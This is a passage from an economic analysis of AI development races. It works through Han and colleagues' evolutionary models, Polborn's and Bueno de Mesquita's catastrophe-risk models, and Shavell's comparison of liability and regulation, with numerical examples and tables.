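| Conditionally safe | 1 | 2 |
| Always unsafe | 2(1 − p_r) | 2(1 − p_r) |

Against an even mix, competition favours conditional safety if

1 + 2 > 4(1 − p_r), or **p_r > 0.25**.

In a long race, the two thresholds are in the reverse order from a short race. Between 0.25 and 0.50, competition favours conditional safety, and an industry of conditionally safe teams never skips safety work. Each team earns 1, but would earn between 1 and 1.5 if the whole industry were unsafe. Han and colleagues write that some conditions "require the promotion of risk-taking as opposed to compliance to safety regulations".

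They describe the conduct to be promoted as speedy innovation, which is a little misleading. As they point out, the speed advantage s does not appear in the long-race collective threshold, because unsafe teams split the same market each round however fast they move. The whole gain comes from not paying for safety work, and it is modest. At a setback probability of 0.4, an unsafe industry earns 1.2 per team, 20% more than a safe one, and even at the bottom of the dilemma zone the gain is only 50%. By comparison, a safety mandate in a short race could triple earnings.

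Adding teams also widens the dilemma zone. With N teams and no detection, the collective threshold is Nc/b, because every team bears the full safety cost while the market stays the same size. The selection threshold for conditional safety is c/b for any number of teams. With b = 6 and c = 1, the dilemma zone runs from 0.17 to 0.33 for two teams and from 0.17 to 0.83 for five. Most of the extra width comes from duplicated safety work, so sharing the cost of tests would also narrow the zone, without requiring anyone to take more risk.

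### Where a short race becomes a long one

Nothing jumps as W grows. Putting the prize back into the formulas, with B still at 10,000 and no detection, gives these thresholds.

| Race length (W) | Prize per round | Collective threshold | Selection threshold, conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 9,100 | 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
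| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The thresholds cross when W is about 9,100 and the setback probability is 0.45. This agrees with the simulations of Han and colleagues, in which the change occurs at around 10,000 rounds. At the crossing there is no dilemma zone, so competition favours the better conduct at every level of risk, and neither kind of rule would help.

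The crossing at 9,100 rounds depends on the size of the prize. With a prize ten times as large, it would be at about 91,000 rounds. In both cases, the conflict reverses once the prize per round falls to roughly a quarter of the interim benefit. The speed advantage makes little difference, since doubling s to 3 moves the crossing only to about 11,500 rounds.

### What detection changes

Detection barely matters in a short race, but in a long race the customers' money is nearly all there is.

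When two unsafe teams compete, nobody earns the interim benefit in a round where both are found out, which happens with probability p_fo². Each team's average income falls from 2 to 2(1 − p_fo²), and the collective threshold becomes

**p_r > 1 − 1/(2(1 − p_fo²))**.

The selection threshold for conditional safety is always half of this. The threshold for teams that are always safe behaves differently.

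| Detection probability | Collective threshold | Selection threshold, conditionally safe | Selection threshold, always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | below 0 |
| 0.71 | 0 | 0 | below 0 |

At a detection probability of about 0.71, a safe industry does better than an unsafe one even if unsafe development never causes a disaster. Unsafe developers are caught so often that the money they save on safety no longer makes up for the sales they lose.

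The clearest case of a reversed conflict is in the last column, with a detection probability of 0.5 and a setback probability of 0.2. A safe team earns 1 against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe team earns 0.96 and 1.2. Each team does better by being safe, whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both were unsafe. These are Dawes's two properties of a social dilemma, with safe and unsafe behaviour exchanged. When customers abandon an unsafe team, its safe rival gets the whole market, so part of the reward for being safe is income taken from the unsafe team.

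Han and colleagues simulated the effect of detection at a setback probability of 0.4. Conditionally safe teams did better against unsafe ones when detection was low, and always safe teams did better when it was high. According to their formulas, a population with no detection spends about 73% of the time conditionally safe, 13% always safe and 14% always unsafe. With detection at 0.6, the unsafe share falls below 1%, and the two safe strategies share the rest about equally. Average earnings are close to 1 in both cases, though an undetected unsafe industry would earn 1.2.

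They conclude that less monitoring raises welfare when the setback probability is low or intermediate. For instance, if the setback probability is 0.1 and detection is 0.5, ending detection moves the industry into the innovation zone, where unsafe teams earn 1.8 each. When the setback probability is high, an intermediate level of monitoring gives the highest welfare. This is probably because monitoring can also catch a conditionally safe team that has copied an unsafe rival, so very heavy monitoring weakens the teams that retaliate.

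This advice assumes that customers quickly forget. In the basic model, an unsafe team that is found out loses only one round's income. Han and colleagues also analysed a version in which it loses its income for a substantial part of the race. The short-race results did not change, but the long-race results became the same as if unsafe teams were always found out. An unsafe industry then earns practically nothing, a safe one is better at every level of risk, and there is no case for promoting risk-taking. Where one scandal can ruin a supplier's reputation for years, occasional detection is enough to remove that case.

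### Does the reversal depend on copying?

With no detection and no conditionally safe teams, the ordinary conflict returns. The selection threshold for always safe teams is then 0.64 and the collective threshold is 0.50, so between these values, competition favours unsafe development although everyone would earn more by being safe. The two thresholds meet when the detection probability reaches about 0.18. Below that level, the reversal depends on rivals seeing and responding to each other's conduct, but above it, detection by customers is enough.

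The version that depends on rivals rests on a questionable payoff, which exempts a conditionally safe team from the setback risk even while it copies an unsafe rival. In the preprint, Han and colleagues assume that a team's setback probability rises in proportion to the share of rounds in which it skips precautions. By that rule, the team should earn 2(1 − p_r) against an unsafe rival instead of 2. With the risk included, competition favours conditional safety if

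1 + 2(1 − p_r) > 4(1 − p_r), or **p_r > 0.50**.

This is the collective threshold, so the dilemma zone disappears. A team whose rival will copy it is in effect choosing for both, so it chooses whichever is better for the pair, safe or unsafe development.

Han and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. In their variant with shared risk, the unsafe team's rival also loses a fraction of its payoff when a disaster occurs. As that fraction rises from zero to one half and then to one, the selection threshold for conditional safety rises from 0.25 to 0.33 and then to 0.50, while the collective threshold does not change. They report that the long-race dilemma zone shrinks and disappears, which reduces the need for regulation. They describe the findings in their abstract as robust to collective setbacks, which is true of short races but not of this part of the reversal in long races.

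Fudenberg and Koh's model of shared risk has a similar pattern. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that low risk sustains perpetual racing in the model and high risk rules it out.

Even if the exemption stands, the welfare loss depends on the industry becoming uniform. An always unsafe team earns 2(1 − p_r) against either kind of rival. A few conditionally safe teams in an unsafe industry earn more than that, and at setback probabilities below 0.50, a few unsafe teams in a conditionally safe industry earn more than the rest. The two kinds of team earn the same when the conditionally safe share is 2p_r, or 80% at a setback probability of 0.4. Everyone then earns 1.2, as in an all-unsafe industry, so a policy of promoting risk would gain nothing. The loss appears in the results because, in the model, one strategy can take over the whole population before another appears,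 but real industries are rarely so uniform.

The reversal that works through customers is more robust. At a detection probability of 0.5 and a setback probability of 0.2, a safe team that also suffers from its unsafe rival's disasters earns 1.44 against that rival instead of 1.8. This is still more than the 1.2 it would earn by being unsafe too.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's conduct. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. But copying does not fully explain their choices, because they were also more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and their first choices predicted their later ones.

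Companies also have to discover what their rivals are doing before they can copy it, and skipped tests are probably even harder to see than the hidden capabilities in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. With the original payoffs, a delay in discovery does surprisingly little damage. If a conditionally safe team needs a fraction f of the race to discover that its rival is unsafe, the selection threshold is (1 + 1.8f)/(4 + 0.4f), which stays below the collective threshold unless discovery takes more than five eighths of the race. But if retaliating teams bear their share of the risk, any delay creates an ordinary conflict in which unsafe development is too attractive.

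*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, the network study by Cimpeanu and colleagues, left out conditional teams. It still describes a long-race region that needs more risk-taking, and the formulas support this where detection is high enough. At a detection probability of 0.6, one of the values used in the study, the region covers setback probabilities from zero to 0.22. Networks with a few highly connected developers reduced unsafe development almost everywhere, in both short and long races. That reduction improves welfare in a short race's dilemma zone but, by the same measure, would lower it in a long race's dilemma zone.

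### When the length of the race changes

Han and colleagues treat the race length as fixed. Changing it can change the right policy, even if the technology is equally dangerous. The recommendations below come from the model with conditionally safe teams in the population and no detection.

| Setback probability | Long race (W = 1,000,000) | Short race (W = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | No rule needed | No rule needed |
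| 0.25 to 0.34 | Encourage risk-taking | No rule needed |
| 0.34 to 0.50 | Encourage risk-taking | Require safety work |
| 0.50 to 0.77 | No rule needed | Require safety work |
| Above 0.77 | No rule needed | No rule needed |

The advice reverses only between 0.34 and 0.50. At 0.4, a regulator who believed the race was long would encourage teams to skip safety work. If the race then became short, each team would earn about 46 per round instead of the 51 it could earn in a safe industry. Competition would not correct this even if the regulator withdrew its encouragement, because the selection threshold in a short race is far above 0.4. The regulator would have to impose a safety rule on an industry used to working without one.

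The wider range, from 0.50 to 0.77, may be more troublesome because nothing seems wrong beforehand. At a setback probability of 0.6, no team in an industry of conditionally safe teams gains by becoming unsafe as long as W is above 5,000. Below that, winning the prize is worth more than the income a team loses when its rivals retaliate. Below about 2,900, competition favours unsafe development even in an evenly mixed industry. A record of good conduct over many rounds would give no warning of this, since the same firms with the same habits behaved well only because the prize was distant or small.

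A long race may also become short as it nears its end. Two level teams with 1,000 rounds left of a million-round race are in much the same position as teams starting a short one, and each has reason to speed up. The model excludes this late change because each team keeps one strategy for the whole race and none of the three strategies depends on how near the finish is, but real developers may see the finish approaching.

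The danger of such a sprint depends on how the risk of a setback is calculated. If the probability is proportional to the share of rounds in which a team skips precautions, a sprint over the last 1,000 rounds carries only a thousandth of the full risk. That rule would be reasonable if every round's tests mattered equally, but it badly understates the danger of skipping precautions at the end if the most capable systems come last.

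Unsafe conduct can also change the length of the race, which Han and colleagues name as a limitation of their model. Accumulated discoveries of unsafe work might delay everyone, as might a loss of public trust in AI. In a short race, such a delay doesn't deter unsafe development much. If unsafe development makes the race 1.2 times as long, and cutting safety still makes a team 1.5 times as fast as its rival, the collective threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.20 because an unsafe industry now wins its prizes less often. The selection threshold falls only from 0.78 to 0.73, since an unsafe team still takes the whole prize from a safe one. This widens the dilemma zone and strengthens the case for a safety rule. If the delay cancels the speed advantage completely, the zone runs from zero to 0.67.

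Talk about the race might have a similar effect. Han and colleagues suggest that the way people frame the race, including how close they say advanced AI is, could strongly influence how it unfolds. In the model, teams copy strategies that have earned higher payoffs, so their beliefs about when the race will end don't affect their choices. But firms that plan ahead could behave as if a long race were short if they heard that advanced AI was close. At a setback probability of 0.6, they would then skip safety work and earn 0.8 per round instead of 1, in a race that needed no regulation under the model.

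It is also hard to assign a single length to the race. Han and colleagues note that broad goals such as artificial general intelligence will require solutions to several smaller problems, which developers may solve on different time scales. A company could be in a long race to improve a product that already sells well and in a short one for a breakthrough that would make the product obsolete. The same safety rule could then do more harm than good in one part of the company and be badly needed in another.

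## Harm to people outside the race

*To Regulate or Not* counts only developers' payoffs as social welfare, so the conflict that justifies regulation in its model is between one firm's interests and those of its industry. The model leaves out customers, pedestrians put at risk by self-driving cars, and workers replaced by the technology.

An industry's interests can also conflict with the public's. If skipping safety work made every firm richer and hurt only bystanders, the firms would have no conflict with one another, and the race would fall in the model's innovation zone, where no rule is needed. Many people who want AI regulated have the conflict between industry and the public in mind.

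The conflict among firms is still worth studying because it can do damage even without a conflict between firms and society. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead firms to deploy a risky AI system too early for society, even when maximising their joint profit would give them the same incentives as society. Firms in their model can also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience.

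### What the shared-risk variant covers

Han and colleagues recognise that a disaster may have repercussions for "the other participants or society as a whole", and refer readers to a supplement for details. The supplement's formulas cover only the other participants. They belong to the shared-risk variant, in which an unsafe team's disaster also reduces its safe rival's payoff by a fraction γ.

When two unsafe teams compete in this variant, each loses earnings only from its own disasters. γ matters only when a safe team faces an unsafe rival, so it has no effect on the collective threshold, which compares an all-safe industry with an all-unsafe one. The variant therefore leaves out harm between teams in the all-unsafe industry, where disasters are most common.

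It is easy to fill this gap. Suppose a disaster at either firm ruins both, and that the two firms' disasters are independent. Two unsafe teams then keep their gains only if both escape, which has a probability of (1 − p_r)². In a short race with s at 1.5, the safe industry does better if

1 > 1.5(1 − p_r)², or **p_r > 0.18**.

Without mutual harm, this threshold is 0.33. The selection threshold also falls, from 0.78 to 0.71, because unsafe teams do worse against each other. The dilemma zone still widens because its lower limit falls further than its upper limit.

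In a long race without detection, both thresholds are 0.29 with mutual harm, compared with 0.50 in the original variant with γ at 1. Neither case has a dilemma zone. For setback probabilities between 0.29 and 0.50, the original variant therefore favours unsafe development, even though an industry facing mutual harm would earn more by being safe.

### The external harm ratio

The external harm ratio, h, is the harm a disaster does to people outside the race divided by the gains the developer loses. If a defect in driving software costs its maker $100 million in lost gains and the resulting crashes cost other people $300 million, h is 3. Han and colleagues do not use this ratio, so the formulas below extend their model.

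In a short race, each team in an unsafe industry earns s, in the units used earlier, and loses it with probability p_r. When that happens, outsiders lose another hs. The team's contribution to welfare is therefore s(1 − p_r) − hsp_r, or s(1 − (1 + h)p_r), and the safe industry is better if

**p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h)**.

By the same reasoning, the collective threshold for a long race without detection is 0.5/(1 + h). With s at 1.5, the thresholds are as follows.

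| External harm ratio (h) | Short race: collective | Short race: selection | Long race: collective | Long race: selection, conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Harm to people outside the race does not change the selection thresholds, because it does not reduce any firm's earnings. The thresholds would change only if firms had to pay for that harm.

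In a short race, harm to outsiders turns most of the innovation zone into a dilemma zone. The next table shows welfare per team and round, including this harm and the interim income.

| Setback probability | No mandate, h = 0 | No mandate, h = 1 | No mandate, h = 9 | Safety mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73.2 | 69.3 | 38.5 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 69.3 | 61.6 | 0 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 61.6 | 46.2 | −77 | 51 |
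| 0.3 | 53.9 | 30.8 | −154 | 51 |

When the probability of a setback is 0.1 and outsiders lose nine times as much as the developer, a mandate is well worth having even if it would cost the industry a quarter of its earnings.

The enlarged dilemma zone includes cases in which developers have good reason to oppose a safety mandate together, even though society would gain from it. With a setback probability of 0.2 and an h of 1, for example, a mandate lowers each developer's earnings from 61.6 to 51, a loss of 10.6, but spares outsiders an average of 15.4. In the original dilemma zone, developers that understood their situation would welcome a rule that bound them all. In these added cases, no amount of trust between developers would produce the safe outcome, because they would all earn less from it.

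The claim that long races call for more risk-taking is even more sensitive to outside harm. At a setback probability of 0.4, the unsafe industry's 20% advantage disappears if outsiders lose a quarter as much as the developer. Once h exceeds 1, the collective threshold falls below the selection threshold for conditionally safe teams. Between the two thresholds, competition makes developers too careless, as it does in a short race, which is a reason to restrain risk-taking rather than promote it.

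This also weakens the link between race length and policy. When h is above 1 and the population includes conditionally safe teams, the collective threshold is below the selection threshold at every race length, so length affects only the width of the dilemma zone.

When safe rivals share the risk of a disaster, less harm to outsiders is enough to reverse the conflict in a long race. In Han and colleagues' variant, where safe rivals lose a fraction γ of their payoff, the conflict reverses once h exceeds 1 − γ. If a disaster ruins the whole industry, any harm to outsiders makes competition too lax about safety.

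Enough harm to outsiders also removes the reversal that works through customers. In the earlier example, with a detection probability of 0.5 and a setback probability of 0.2, both teams developed safely although both would have earned more by developing unsafely. If h is above two thirds, safe development is also better for society, and the race is in the compliance zone.

### How large the ratio might be

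The ratio h depends on how much the developer has to lose as well as on the technology. In the short race, an unsafe team that meets an unsafe rival stands to lose about 5,100 over the whole race, so a disaster that causes 5,000 of harm to outsiders has an h of about 1. In the race of a million rounds, the team stands to lose about 1.3 million, and the same disaster has an h of about 0.004. In a long race without shared risk, outside harm changes the direction of policy only if it exceeds everything the developer would have earned in the race. Faulty office software is unlikely to do that much harm, but a system that helps someone start an epidemic could do far more.

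When the harm is very large, the thresholds fall almost to zero. If outsiders lose 999 times as much as the developer, the short-race collective threshold is one in 3,000. The decision then depends on whether anyone can show that the risk is smaller than that.

Some harms also leave the developer's gains intact, such as fraud that criminals commit with a product that keeps selling. The ratio cannot describe these harms because it multiplies the developer's loss, and here the developer loses nothing. If all the harm is of this kind, the developer's own setback probability is zero, and competition will favour unsafe development in a short race however much the public suffers.

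Adding h requires somebody to decide how many dollars of profit an injury is worth, which is the kind of comparison between people that Dawes wanted to avoid.

### Benefits to users

The model also leaves out the public's gains from AI. Products are usually worth more to customers than they pay for them, and other people may gain from cheaper medicines or faster research. Including these benefits can strengthen the case for faster development, but the result depends on whether a disaster would take them away.

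Let u be the benefit to the public in a short race, as a multiple of what developers earn. Suppose first that a disaster destroys this benefit, for example because the authorities withdraw the product. The collective threshold becomes (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h/(1 + u)), so public benefits have the same effect as dividing h by 1 + u. If h is 9, raising u from 0 to 9 raises the threshold from 0.03 to 0.18, but no value of u can raise it above the original 0.33.

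If the public keeps its benefits after a disaster, those benefits count for more, and the threshold becomes (1 − 1/s)(1 + u)/(1 + h). When u equals h, the two corrections cancel and the original threshold holds. When u is 1 and there is no outside harm, the threshold is 0.67, and a safety mandate would do damage over a range twice as wide as the original. A regulator who counts the harm to the public but not the benefits can therefore be as wrong as one who ignores both.

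Both formulas assume that the public benefits in proportion to how fast breakthroughs arrive. If a race produces only one breakthrough and getting it earlier has no value, even large benefits to users do not justify taking a risk with it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that an earlier arrival is worth a great deal. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. In his models, which allow for progress in safety while development waits, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He considers only people who already exist, who will die anyway without some great advance and so have more to gain from haste. Someone who also cares about future generations would consider a catastrophe far worse, because it could prevent all of those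 generations from living.

Bostrom's argument concerns a breakthrough, and it does not carry over to ordinary products in a long race. There, unsafe firms merely save the cost of safety work. Suppose users gain as much as developers take in sales, which is 2 per team and round. A safe industry then produces 1 for each developer and 2 for its users. An unsafe one produces 2 for each, or 4 in total, and loses it all in a disaster. The safe industry is better if

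3 > 4(1 − p_r), or **p_r > 0.25**.

Without users, the threshold was 0.50. Users gain nothing extra from the risk but could lose what the product gave them, so counting them strengthens the case for safety. If faster progress made products 50% more valuable to users, the threshold would be 0.40, still below 0.50. If users kept everything after a disaster and gained nothing from speed, the threshold would stay at 0.50.

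### A disaster that strikes every firm

So far, firms have been able to ignore most of the harm they do. A firm's owners and staff cannot ignore a catastrophe that would also kill or ruin them, but Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, shows why even that danger may not make them careful enough.

His historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided he would stop if the chance of this was more than about three in a million. He was therefore willing to accept some risk of a catastrophe that would have killed him too, in order to win.

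In Polborn's model, each player decides how powerful to make its technology, for instance by choosing what an AI system may do without permission. A catastrophe happens if any player's technology reaches a certain level of power, but nobody knows what that level is, so the risk depends on the most powerful version anyone builds. If there is a catastrophe, every player loses 1. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize worth v to the winner, and more powerful technology gives a player a better chance of winning. The number α determines how much extra power improves that chance. With two players, one with 10% more power than the other wins 57% of the time if α is 3 and 95% of the time if α is 30.

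No player wants to be more cautious than its most reckless rival. The player at the highest level sets the risk, so any player below that level can become more powerful without adding to it. All players therefore end up at the same level, and the only remaining question is whether any of them wants to go higher.

Take two players with α at 3 and a prize worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the risk rises in proportion to power. From a level where the risk is P, a player that adds 1% more power raises its chance of winning by about 0.75 percentage points, which is worth 0.075 per unit of power if nothing goes wrong. The risk also rises by 1% of its current value, and a catastrophe would cost the player its safety plus an even chance of the prize, or 1.05 in all. The player has no reason to go further once

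(1 − P) × 0.075 = P × 1.05, which gives **P = 6.7%**.

Neither player wants this result. If both had taken no risk, each would have had an even chance of the prize, for an expected gain of 0.05. At a risk of 6.7%, each instead has an expected loss of 0.02. When α is 30, the risk is 42% and the expected loss is 0.39. If the advantage is decisive enough, the players abandon all restraint even when they value the prize far less than survival.

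The player most eager to win sets the level of risk for everybody. If α is 3 and one of the two players values the prize at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the risk rises from 6.7% to 23%, even though the other player is as cautious as before.

Polborn also finds that two players are the worst case, provided that nobody values the prize more than survival. With more players, a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the player who causes it. But his proof considers only small increases, and players may prefer a large one. With ten players and α at 30, his formula gives a 21% risk of catastrophe. A player who then increased its power by 10% would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66%, while the risk of catastrophe would rise only to 23%. Players would therefore choose the increase, so the group cannot stay at 21%. The table compares the formula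 with the lowest risk at which no player gains from an increase of any size.

| Players | α = 3, formula | α = 3, any step | α = 30, formula | α = 30, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

Two players remain the worst case in this example, but extra players help less than the formula suggests, especially when an advantage is decisive.

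Polborn's model has no innovation zone. The winner gets the same prize whether the technology is powerful or weak, so the players as a group gain nothing by taking a risk. A rule that held everyone to the safe level would therefore help at any probability of catastrophe above zero. This result follows from the assumption that the prize is fixed, and it would change if more powerful technology also created more value.

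### Racing when success is worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. In their model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

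In a simple example that is not taken from their model, two firms each choose whether to race or pause. AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, but it has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm would lose 200, whichever one built the AGI. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

| A firm's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −80 |
| Race | −20 | −50 |

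A firm that races alone expects to gain 60 and lose 80, so it would rather nobody built AGI. But if its rival is racing, it faces the 40% risk anyway, and joining gives it an even chance of the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's account of the paper (2026), saying that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

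Making the catastrophe worse does not give a firm a reason to pause when its rival is racing. If the loss from a catastrophe is 400 instead of 200, the firm is 160 worse off if it pauses and 130 worse off if it races, so the difference is still 30. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of when firms invest. It describes a "suicide region", where competition pushes firms to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. The paper presents this as a challenge to the logic of mutually assured destruction, in which a sufficiently terrible shared outcome keeps everyone from acting.

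This conclusion holds only if a firm's decision to race leaves the total risk unchanged. In the example, one racing firm is as dangerous as two, because only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that each firm's system carries its own 40% risk, even if it finishes second. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 64%, and each firm expects to lose 110. A firm that pauses while its rival races expects to lose only 80, and pausing is also better if the rival pauses. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. If the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe and the risk is high enough, both firms pausing can be the only stable outcome.

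*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* seems to contradict this, since it finds that a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety. The results probably differ because the competitors face different choices. Pausing removes one source of danger completely. Competitors that stay in the race choose only how careful to be, and their own care protects them less if the outcome also depends on a rival's. When the danger comes from every firm, firms may therefore decide to stop, but those that continue may be less careful.

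Polborn's earlier model falls between the two cases, because a player that goes beyond its rivals adds to the risk it faces. A worse catastrophe deters such players somewhat. With two players and α at 3, the risk falls from 6.7% to 3.5% when the loss rises from 10 to 20 times the value of the prize.

### The number of firms and their resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms increases both its total speed and the chance that AGI, once it arrives, causes doom, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that extra teams widen the dilemma zone in short races, but not with Polborn's earlier paper, where the risk was highest with two players.

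The disagreement matters for competition policy. If regulators let five firms merge into two, the 2026 model predicts a safer race. In the example from Polborn's 2025 model, with α at 3, the same merger raises the risk from 4.7% to 6.7%, and only a merger into a single firm would remove the competitive pressure. Firms in the 2025 model don't divide a budget between speed and safety, so splitting the industry can't leave them short of resources for safety. AI developers do have to divide computing power and skilled staff between the two, so the 2026 model is probably the better guide to a merger. The 2025 model is still a reason to worry that two well-matched rivals can push each other to extremes.

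In the 2026 model, limiting each firm's resources, for example by capping computing power, always delays AGI. Whether it also makes AGI less dangerous on arrival depends on the number of firms. Above the critical number, it does. Below that number, reaching AGI is worth something to the firms, and a limit leaves them fewer resources for safety as well as speed.

In a crowded race, a cap both delays AGI and makes it safer. With few firms, it still delays AGI but leaves fewer resources for safety work. Suppose a cap postpones AGI by five years and raises the chance of doom at arrival from 10% to 12%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what people do with the five years and how much they value them. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

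A public project that puts safety ahead of speed may also help. Adding a competitor would normally make the race more dangerous, but according to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more cautious. The paper's abstract makes the weaker claim that cautious public entry is among the measures that can improve welfare in some environments.

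Bueno de Mesquita also argues that companies that ask for regulation need not be acting out of public spirit, because common rules relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. This fits the two firms in the example, which would each lose 50 by racing and nothing by pausing.

Firms will want a rule for this reason only if the risk to themselves is large enough. In the example, the two firms are jointly better off pausing if the chance of a catastrophe is above 20%. If the rest of the world would lose ten times as much as the two firms together, and its possible gains from AGI are ignored, pausing is better for everyone taken together when the chance is above 2.2%. Between 2.2% and 20%, the firms would jointly prefer to race, and only people outside the race would have a reason to ask for the rule.

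## Whether liability or voluntary commitments can replace regulation

Liability and enforceable commitments, like safety rules, can bring a developer's interests into line with society's. Liability makes the developer pay for the harm it causes, and an enforceable commitment penalizes it for breaking a promise. Both leave the developer free to decide how much safety work to do. If either works well enough, explicit regulation is unnecessary, even where the developer's interests would otherwise conflict with society's.

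Liability and commitments deal with different conflicts. Liability makes a developer take account of people outside the race, while commitments between developers limit what they do to each other.

### How liability is supposed to work

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the basic economic argument. A firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. An accident does harm h to other people. The social goal is to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm whenever it causes an accident, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and it chooses the level of care that is best for society.

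Under the negligence rule, which is much more common, the firm pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts set the right standard, the firm meets it, because that costs less than paying damages. But the courts have to work out the right standard and how careful the firm was, whereas under strict liability they only have to measure the harm.

The negligence rule also does little to limit how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes. Shavell mentions research and development as conduct that courts would struggle to include in the standard of care. An AI developer that tested each system as thoroughly as a court expected would owe nothing for the remaining risk, so it could ignore that risk when deciding whether to build a more powerful system.

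### Who knows, who can pay, who sues and what it costs

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Differences in knowledge are usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation, because a developer sees its own test results and a regulator may not. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) represents this by assuming that each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how the harm varies across firms and so has to set the same standard for all of them.

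In an invented example, two developers each have a 10% chance of causing an accident if they take no care. Spending x million dollars on care divides that chance by 1 + x. An accident would cost other people $490 million if the first developer caused it and $2,890 million if the second did. The total of spending on care and expected harm is lowest when the first developer spends $6 million on care and the second spends $16 million. A regulator that knows only the average harm requires each to spend $12 million on care. The table shows the combined cost of care and expected harm for the two developers, in millions of dollars.

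| Chance that victims sue | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46.0 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| 50% | 48.9 | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| 10% | 81.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

If victims always sue, liability gives the best result, and regulation makes the less dangerous developer spend twice what it should. If they sue half the time, combining the two works best. The threat of lawsuits already makes the more dangerous developer spend about $11 million, so the regulator can lower its standard to $6 million, which suits the less dangerous one. If victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing to regulation. Shavell proves that each of these outcomes can occur and that using both is generally best when liability is weakened but still has some force.

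In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the risk that the firms do not, as a public authority might if it collected reports of failures from every AI company. Liability cannot correct for a firm's mistaken belief that its system is safe, because the firm expects never to pay damages.

Firms' limited ability to pay is a more serious problem for AI liability. Shavell points out that even a large firm may be able to do more harm than its assets could cover, which leaves it with too little reason to be careful. A maker of driving software could probably compensate the victims of a crash, but no company could do so for a global epidemic.

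A firm that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has a stronger incentive to take precautions under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Suppose a $10 million precaution cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 3%. It prevents $20 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, a firm with $400 million in assets would save only $8 million by taking it, so it would not. Under a negligence rule, taking the precaution frees the firm from liability, which removes a 5% chance of losing $400 million and is therefore worth $20 million to the firm. However, the court has to know that the precaution was worthwhile, which requires much of the same knowledge a regulator would need.

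Victims may also fail to sue because they cannot trace the harm to its source, or because each of many people loses too little to make suing worthwhile. After a vehicle crash, the victim and the manufacturer can be identified, but if a criminal uses a downloaded AI model to write software for stealing money, the victims may never learn which model it was. The usual remedy is to raise the damages. If a firm pays for only one accident in ten, making it pay ten times the harm restores its incentive to prevent accidents, but it then needs ten times the assets to cover the payment.

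Administrative cost is harder to judge. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. However, those costs arise only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator also has to inspect firms that never hurt anybody. He adds that ordinary insurance compensates victims more cheaply, so the liability system is worth its cost mainly if it makes firms more careful.

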